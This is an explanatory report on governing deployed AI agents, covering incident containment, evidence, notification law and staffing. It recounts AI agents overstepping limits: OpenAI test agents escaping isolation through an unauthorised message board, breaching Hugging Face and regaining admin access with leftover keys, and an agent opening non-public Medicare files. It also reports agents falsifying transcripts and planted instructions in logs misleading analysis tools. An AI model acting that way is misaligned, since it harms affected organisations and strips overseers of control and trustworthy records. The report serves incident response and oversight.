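Technicians might stop an ordinary attack by disconnecting an infected computer, but closing an agent's visible session may not stop its work, because the agent may be running in several copies or have started other agents and scheduled jobs. Cutting off its tools is safer because this also stops copies that nobody knew about. The coalition advises disabling tools to contain agents, and the cyber agencies recommend software that automatically reduces an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After cutting off the tools, the responder should list any half-finished work.

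In the coalition's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline and consults the legal department. If an agent is still acting, the commander should pause it first and consult afterwards. If an hour's pause delays work worth $200, and an incident left running for that hour would cost $20,000, pausing is cheaper when the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1 per cent.

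Stopping an agent after an incident does not disable its credentials, so administrators have to revoke them and any it passed on, as they do when retiring an agent. They should also look for accounts the agent created and replace every credential it issued or could read. For the helpdesk agent, that includes every password it reset during the incident.

### Preserving the evidence and finding the cause

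The coalition advises making forensic copies before containment, but delaying containment is risky while an agent is still deleting things. Cutting off the agent's tools first mostly solves this problem, because its memory and conversation history stay intact for copying. The coalition also lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history as ways to contain a system with memory, but doing either before making a copy destroys some of the best evidence.

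Investigators need the user's prompts, the agent's instructions, the model version and settings, the tool calls, the documents the agent retrieved and its raw outputs. Saving the outputs matters more than it does with ordinary software, because rerunning the model may not reproduce them. If a vendor hosts the model, some of the record is on the vendor's servers, and the deployer should ask the vendor on the first day not to delete it. The cyber agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them.

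When investigators ask an agent why it did something, its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what led to the action. They can learn more by rerunning the agent in a sandbox from the saved state and changing one thing at a time, for instance by removing a suspicious ticket. Rare errors take many runs to reproduce. If the agent makes the mistake once in 200 runs on average, investigators need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

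The cause may also lie outside the agent. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding causes in the whole system instead of in one faulty part. If an agent deleted a database, investigators using CAST would ask why the agent had permission to delete it, why nobody had to approve the deletion, and why the same key gave access to the backup.

AI tools can help summarise long logs, but the coalition warns that attackers can target these tools too. A planted instruction that misled the first agent may still be in the logs and mislead the tool reading them, so the analysis should run in a sandbox.

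### Repairing the damage and restoring autonomy

Restoring a backup is the usual way to repair damaged data, but it can remove legitimate work. Suppose the finance agent wrongly charges 300 customers a late fee between 9 and 11 a.m., while staff record 600 genuine payments. Restoring the 9 a.m. backup would delete both the fees and the payments. It is better to reverse the fees individually, which requires a log that identifies each one. Staff then have to refund customers who have already paid the fee and correct any emails the agent sent.

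The agent's memory also needs correcting. If it still contains a note that disputed invoices incur a fee, the agent may repeat the mistake soon after it returns to service.

The coalition suggests reviewing the incident within one or two weeks of its resolution, without looking for someone to blame, and giving each improvement an owner and a deadline. Human errors are often followed by a reminder or more training. After an agent's error, the organisation should change a permission or an enforced rule if that could have prevented the action, rather than add a sentence to the prompt. It should also add the incident and variations on it to the agent's tests.

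An agent can be restarted with less autonomy than it had before, whereas an ordinary service is usually either running or not. The helpdesk agent might at first only read tickets, then propose resets for an engineer to approve, then perform five resets an hour without approval, and finally return to its old limit of 20. The coalition recommends a phased return with criteria for each stage, extra monitoring and approval from the organisation's leaders. The leaders should set the criteria before the backlog of tickets puts everyone under pressure to hurry.

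### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at the AI company OpenAI in July 2026 tested most of these steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents exploited a shared internal service to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and compromised parts of its live systems between 11 and 13 July.

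In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The researchers, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

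| Date (2026) | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| **27 June** | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
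| **5 July** | The shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the known weakness; tests resumed on 7 July |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| **19 July** | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

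On 27 June, staff correctly traced real activity to its source but made the wrong decision and let it continue. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the weakness as one of incident response, and the table largely supports that reading.

OpenAI's work on 5 July was reasonable by the standards of ordinary incident response. It contained the damage, kept the evidence, fixed the vulnerability and told the software's maker. But it treated the service as the problem and put the agents back to work itself, whereas an outside attacker would have had to break in again. By 8 July the agents were on the internet again through a different vulnerability.

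OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. Staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting possible trouble, so an incident could continue for an hour after detection. In July the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

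OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect future incidents.

Containment took longer than responders could have expected on the first day. On 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Revoking the known credentials would not have been enough, because the day before, agents in a separate test had found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that all work involving the model's family had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. An organisation with a complete agent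 registry should be able to contain such an incident faster.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It is resuming other work case by case, under conditions for network access, monitoring and review.

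The investigation shows that establishing what agents did can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free model access. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by making it look as if they had run a different command. The falsifications they saw were small, but are a good reason to compare an agent's transcript with the logs of the systems it acted on.

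OpenAI's investigation process and remedies were outside the researchers' scope, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research agent was looking for public figures on spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. When it couldn't get them in the normal way, it accessed non-public files of the statistics service of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The prime minister gave the date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

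OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* calls the time between discovery and disclosure the most significant delay. The article dates the discovery to both July and mid-August, but Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* also reports August. If mid-August is right, OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the event and about 26 more to tell the government. A faster notification procedure would have shortened only the second delay, which was a failure of judgement, because the longer first delay was a failure of monitoring.

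The notice was also poor. TechRadar reports that OpenAI emailed an address meant for public reports of security flaws. The message opened by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability" identified in a review of model activity, and it recommended that the agency investigate. A busy official might mistake that for a routine bug report. OpenAI should have stated in the first line that its agent had entered the agency's system, when it did so and what it opened, and should also have telephoned. OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

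OpenAI has since disclosed other cases, involving a crime-mapping tool, a Victorian health reporting system and a record of past wildfires. A deployer that finds one incident should likewise search its older logs for the same behaviour and tell the people affected before that search is complete.

### Who must be notified

Most notification laws depend on what happened to data or services, not on whether an agent was involved. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several that can overlap and advises organisations to consult a lawyer. The table gives the main deadlines under four of them, with Singapore's data protection law added:

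| Law | Who has to notify | Whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR** (EU, personal data) | The organisation responsible for the data | The data protection authority, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely; also the people affected if the risk is high |
| **NIS2** (EU, cyber security) | Operators in essential and important sectors | The national authority or response team, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |
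| **DORA** (EU, finance) | Financial firms | Their supervisor, within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| **HIPAA** (US, health) | Health providers and insurers | The patients affected, within 60 days of discovery, and the federal health department |
| **PDPA** (Singapore, personal data) | The organisation responsible for the data | The data protection commission, within three days of judging the breach notifiable |

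All 50 American states have their own breach notification laws. A deployer's contracts may also require it to notify customers or insurers. The deployer should require its vendors to report incidents quickly enough for it to meet its own deadlines.

These laws do not cover agents that exceed their authority without exposing personal data or disrupting a service. OpenAI said the Medicare incident involved no patient records, and Computertrends notes that companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. The Australian government has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. Under these, AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned model behaviour immediately, and a new regulator could penalise them. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. As described, the reporting duty would apply to AI companies, so it may not cover an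 ordinary firm whose helpdesk agent enters a supplier's system.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body. But an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. Under Article 26, companies that use such systems will also have to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident.

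Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, is drafting a voluntary framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Participants would have to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong.

### What incident databases omit

Public databases already collect AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, rely largely on press reports, so they over-represent incidents that are dramatic, visible to outsiders or embarrassing to a famous company. Such a database could not have included the Medicare case in July or August, because nobody had disclosed it.

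Near misses rarely appear in incident databases, although they may be the best guide to which controls are close to failing. Entries also tend to omit details that other deployers would need to learn from them, such as the agent's permissions, its model version and whether anyone had approved the action. MITRE, an American research organisation, accepts more technical submissions for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but incidents without an attacker, such as an agent deleting a database, don't fit easily there.

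METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

Incident databases also can't show how often agents fail, because they don't record how much work agents did without incident. Reported cases could rise from 50 to 100 because agents have become more dangerous, because twice as many are running, or because journalists have become more interested. A deployer can work out the failure rate of its own agents if it counts tasks as well as incidents and near misses. Three wrong suspensions in 1,000 are a reason to restore human approval, while three in 100,000 may be fewer than the finance staff would make.

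## Skills, roles and staff numbers

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced an alert correctly but misjudged it. Governing agents takes technical skill, judgement, and knowledge of both the law and the work the agent does. Few people have all of these, so it helps to split the work into five jobs.

### Five jobs

| Job | Skills it needs | Who tends to do it now |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding what agents may do** | Knowing the business process and the law; judging what an error would cost | Senior managers, with legal, privacy and compliance staff |
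| **Turning decisions into enforced rules** | Software engineering and access control; reading a policy closely enough to find its gaps | Product engineers and security engineers |
| **Reviewing actions** | Expertise in the task; knowing how agents go wrong | Employees who use the agent |
| **Watching for trouble** | Reading logs, setting alerts, basic statistics | The product team for errors, security analysts for attacks |
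| **Responding to trouble** | Stopping an agent safely, preserving evidence, repairing data, knowing whom to notify | Security responders, with the agent's owner and a lawyer |

Companies divide AI governance work among teams in different ways. Half of AI governance professionals typically work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, and Credo AI, which sells governance software. Security staff also help with governance decisions. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, 60 per cent of European respondents had helped develop their organisation's AI policies (*Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*).

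Turning decisions into rules is probably the hardest job to fill, because it requires someone who understands both the policy and the software. The payments company Ant International is trialling a system meant to reduce the need for both skills in one person. A compliance officer can write or check an agent's procedure in ordinary language before software converts it into code. Someone still has to test whether the code follows the procedure.

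Reviewers need to know the work and have some knowledge of agents. IMDA wants them to learn about common agent failures, such as relying on an outdated policy or getting stuck in a loop after an error. They should also know that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately reflect why it acted. Reviewers also need enough standing in the organisation to refuse. A junior clerk who has to justify every refusal to the manager who bought the agent will probably refuse less often than she should.

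One person can do several of these jobs, but some combinations are risky. The person who wants the agent shouldn't be the only one to set its tier, and whoever writes a rule shouldn't be the only one to test it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval.

### Two ways of dividing the work

IMDA gives an example of how to divide responsibilities among four groups. Leaders define the permitted uses, set the approach to risk and decide how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams write baseline safeguards for product teams to adapt, and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the policies and report faults promptly.

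None of these lists includes approving an agent's actions, although IMDA discusses approval at length elsewhere. If a company copies this division of work without assigning approval to anyone, each group may assume another is doing it.

PwC Singapore's division for its report-drafting agents does assign the job:

- The **use case owner** confirms that the agent serves a legitimate business need, and is accountable for its responsible use and for making sure that people oversee it.
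- The **Technology Risk Management team** helps assess security and compliance risks, and advises on access rights, tools and data sources.
- The **AI Factory**, the firm's development team, designs, builds and monitors the agents.
- **End users and subject specialists** check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

This keeps the people who build the agent apart from those who assess its risks, but the risk team only advises, so a determined owner could presumably overrule it. Nobody on the list is responsible for responding to incidents. That may not matter much for an agent whose drafts a specialist always reads, but an agent that pays invoices needs a named responder.

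Many organisations haven't settled who is accountable for mistakes involving AI. In May 2026, the certification body ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Half said their organisation holds human decision-makers ultimately accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out to be wrong. Another 21 per cent said it depends on how serious the mistake is, and 18 per cent said responsibility was ambiguous or had no clear owner. Blaming the person who reviewed the recommendation is fair only if they had enough time and information to catch the error.

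### A central team or owners in each department

The IAPP and Credo AI found no clear best practice for organising a governance team. A central team makes consistent decisions and uses scarce skills efficiently, but it can become a bottleneck. If a company reviewed 500 agents twice a year and each review took two days, the reviews would occupy about nine people full-time. A central team is also unlikely to know each department's own rules, such as a finance department's practice of never charging late fees on disputed invoices.

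Owners in each department know such things, but they may interpret the same policy differently. A department that benefits from an agent's output also has a reason to underestimate the agent's risks.

TELUS, a Canadian communications company, combines the two. Executives appoint *data stewards* in each part of the business, and the company trains them to help colleagues submit AI impact assessments and use data responsibly. A central data office relies on the stewards to pass information to their departments. Agents could be governed in a similar way, with a central team maintaining the registry and the enforced rules while departments own the agents and review their actions. A department would need the central team's agreement only to raise an agent's autonomy.

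### What a small firm can buy in

Smaller organisations tend to start with a senior generalist, according to the IAPP and Credo AI. A 20-person accountancy practice can't employ a specialist for each job, but it can buy much of the technical work. A vendor can supply the enforcement software, a security company can watch alerts overnight, and outside consultants can test the agent or investigate an incident.

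The firm has to make its own decision about what the agent may do with clients' accounts. It could hire an outside accountant to review the agent's work, but a partner would still have to answer to the client. IMDA recommends asking vendors for separate agent identities, access keys with narrow permissions, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, the firm should consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

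A contract for overnight monitoring should let the provider stop the agent without first reaching a partner by phone. Otherwise, damage could continue while the provider waits for an answer. A firm that can't afford overnight monitoring can instead run the agent only during office hours.

### A staffing estimate for a helpdesk

Suppose a helpdesk gets 2,000 tickets a week and divides them as Dayos does, with 60 per cent automated, 30 per cent needing approval and 10 per cent left to people. Reviewers audit 5 per cent of the automated tickets. The minutes per ticket are assumptions.

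| Work | Tickets a week | Minutes each | Hours a week | Extra hours if each takes 50% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving the agent's proposals** | 600 | 6 | 60 | 30 |
| **Handling tickets without the agent** | 200 | 45 | 150 | 75 |
| **Auditing automated tickets** | 60 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | | | **215** | |

The helpdesk needs about six people working 35 hours a week to cover 215 hours of work a week. If leave, illness and training take up eight weeks of each person's year, it needs about seven.

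The figure of 45 minutes per human-only ticket matters most. These tickets are a tenth of the total but take 70 per cent of the hours, and if they took 50 per cent longer, the helpdesk would need two more people. This figure is also the easiest to check, because staff handled the same kinds of ticket before the helpdesk had the agent, and their times should be in the old records.

The six minutes allowed for each approval is the figure a manager is most likely to cut. Allowing one minute instead would save 50 hours of work a week, or more than one salary. But reviewers working that fast may catch too few errors to justify the ten hours a week they would still spend. The number of approvals per person also matters, since Anthropic's testers stopped very few dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Sharing the helpdesk's 120 daily approvals among four people would give each about 30.

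Auditing takes comparatively little staff time. If the agent gets 1 per cent of its automated tickets wrong, a weekly sample of 60 has about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one error. Doubling the sample raises the chance to 70 per cent and takes five more hours a week.

The split may be too optimistic. If the agent resolved only 60 per cent of the tickets in its automated tier, as in one account of Dayos, 480 tickets a week would go back to people. At ten minutes each, these would take 80 hours a week and require more than two extra people.

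Night cover is expensive. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.8 people, or nearly six after allowing for leave, which would almost double the team. A helpdesk can avoid most of this expense by limiting the agent to reversible, rate-limited work at night, with alerts that pause it and call someone at home.

The estimate also leaves out setting policy, writing rules, testing new versions and handling incidents. The best available figure for incidents comes from an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that their organisations averaged 54 agent incidents in a year, counting anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. About nine of these were severe and took more than four hours to contain. If each severe incident occupied three people for two days, including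 repairs, the total would be 54 working days, or about a quarter of one person's year. IBM sells products for governing AI, and its respondents may run many more agents than one helpdesk does. Still, incidents don't arrive evenly, so a team with no spare hours will fall behind on approvals whenever one occurs.

### Shortages, job titles and training

No large survey seems to focus on the people who govern AI agents. The closest ones cover AI governance or cyber security. Most come from organisations that sell training, certificates or software, and so benefit from reports of a skills shortage.

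The largest survey is ISC2's 2025 workforce study, with 16,020 respondents. Verdict's *Filling in the cybersecurity resource gap with AI* reports that 33 per cent of them said they lacked adequate security staff and 29 per cent couldn't afford people with the skills they needed, while 55 per cent thought they had the right staff for the next two to three years. ISACA's 2026 survey results look worse, at least in Europe, where 56 per cent called their teams understaffed and 55 per cent called them underfunded. The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* reports that 42 per cent of the ISACA survey's 147 Indian respondents called their teams understaffed.

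Some organisations have enough people but not the right skills. *SANS Research* (2026), from the training company SANS Institute, surveyed almost 1,000 practitioners, managers and HR staff. Asked to choose the bigger problem, 60 per cent picked not having the right staff and 40 per cent not having enough. A forced choice can't show how many have both problems, and a training company has an obvious interest in the first answer. But the result fits the helpdesk example, where hiring a sixth reviewer won't help if none of the six can judge a change to a system connection.

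New job titles are appearing. Among organisations in the SANS survey that had added roles, 34 per cent had AI security specialists, 32 per cent had AI security engineers and 30 per cent had AI governance analysts. These figures exclude organisations that added no roles, so the shares among all employers must be lower. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5 per cent of cyber security adverts in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2 per cent a year earlier. Markovic's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) notes that the network equipment maker Cisco led the research. Some of these adverts may be for people to use AI tools rather than to govern agents.

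In the IAPP survey, 64 per cent of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18 per cent called it sufficient. Respondents expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year, but 78 per cent expected to need ten or fewer, so a few large organisations raise the average. More than 670 people answered in spring 2024, before most organisations had agents, so the figures are a weak guide to needs in 2026.

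Training budgets have grown since then, but time is still short. In December 2025, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 995 managers of security teams in six countries. Some 73 per cent said their training budget had grown over the past year, while 53 per cent named time or scheduling as the main obstacle to training. An employer who pays for a course but leaves the workload unchanged may get little from it. If each of the six helpdesk staff trained for two hours a week, the total would be 12 hours, or a third of a full-time post, and the staffing plan should include this time.

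Practice seems less common than training. In ISACA's European results, 71 per cent of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident. In a separate ISACA poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 56 per cent didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. A company can find out by stopping one of its agents during a quiet period and timing how long that takes.

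Organisations can also reassign existing staff. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That number is not a benchmark, because few deployers have 150 engineers to move, and an AI laboratory has to protect products used by millions as well as its own agents. But the approach also makes sense for smaller organisations, because an engineer who knows the company's systems can learn access control for agents in months, whereas a newly hired specialist has to learn the systems. Product work will slow down, and managers should accept this openly rather than expect the engineers to do both jobs.

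### How supervision erodes the skill it needs

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in automated factories and aircraft that applies equally to agents. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. People also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so operators are out of practice when they have to take over, which is when the situation is least normal. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned by doing the work themselves, but their successors will lack that experience.

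Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. However, if an agent has an excellent record, a manager would probably cut the training budget.

There is some recent evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

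AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to review a coding agent's work. The sample was small and the test came straight after the task, so the long-term effect is unknown.

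IMDA cites *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support staff in The Quarterly Journal of Economics, to support its warning about lost skills. But the study also found signs of learning, because staff who had used the AI tool still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. The tool suggested replies that staff read and could adapt, which may have helped them learn. Staff would not have this way to learn if an agent closed tickets without showing them its work.

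Junior staff are the most exposed because they learn from routine work. In the SANS survey, 32 per cent of organisations whose roles had changed reported cuts among security analysts and 22 per cent among incident responders. In ISC2's May survey, 56 per cent of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, but 53 per cent said it was creating new ones. The new jobs may not teach the same skills, because someone who starts her career by approving an agent's diagnoses may never learn to diagnose problems herself.

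IMDA warns that staff could lose *tradecraft*, its word for basic working knowledge, and may no longer know how to run a critical process by hand when an agent fails. It advises employers to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough training and real work to keep those skills.

On the helpdesk, engineers could handle 30 of the 600 weekly approval tickets themselves, without seeing the agent's proposals. If handling a ticket by hand takes 20 minutes and approving one takes six, this adds seven hours of work a week. Comparing the engineers' answers with the agent's hidden proposals would also give an independent measure of its accuracy. New staff should do more of this work than experienced staff, even though they are slower.

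A helpdesk whose staff can still do the agent's work may still have too few people to cover for it. If the agent fails for a week and routine tickets take ten minutes each by hand, the workload comes to about 550 hours, but six people can supply only 210. The helpdesk therefore needs a list of which tickets can wait, and other employees who have practised the work recently enough to help.

### What EU law requires of the people in charge

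Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

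An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that resets passwords usually would not. The person overseeing the recruitment agent needs the competence to recognise a good candidate whom it has ranked low, and the authority to override the ranking or stop the agent. An employer who trains her but expects her to accept the agent's shortlist has met only part of the duty.

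The Act's rule on AI literacy, Article 4, is wider because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who operate AI systems know enough about them, taking account of the staff's experience and the people the systems affect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, so deployers should check the amended text for the current wording of Article 4, as earlier guides may be out of date.
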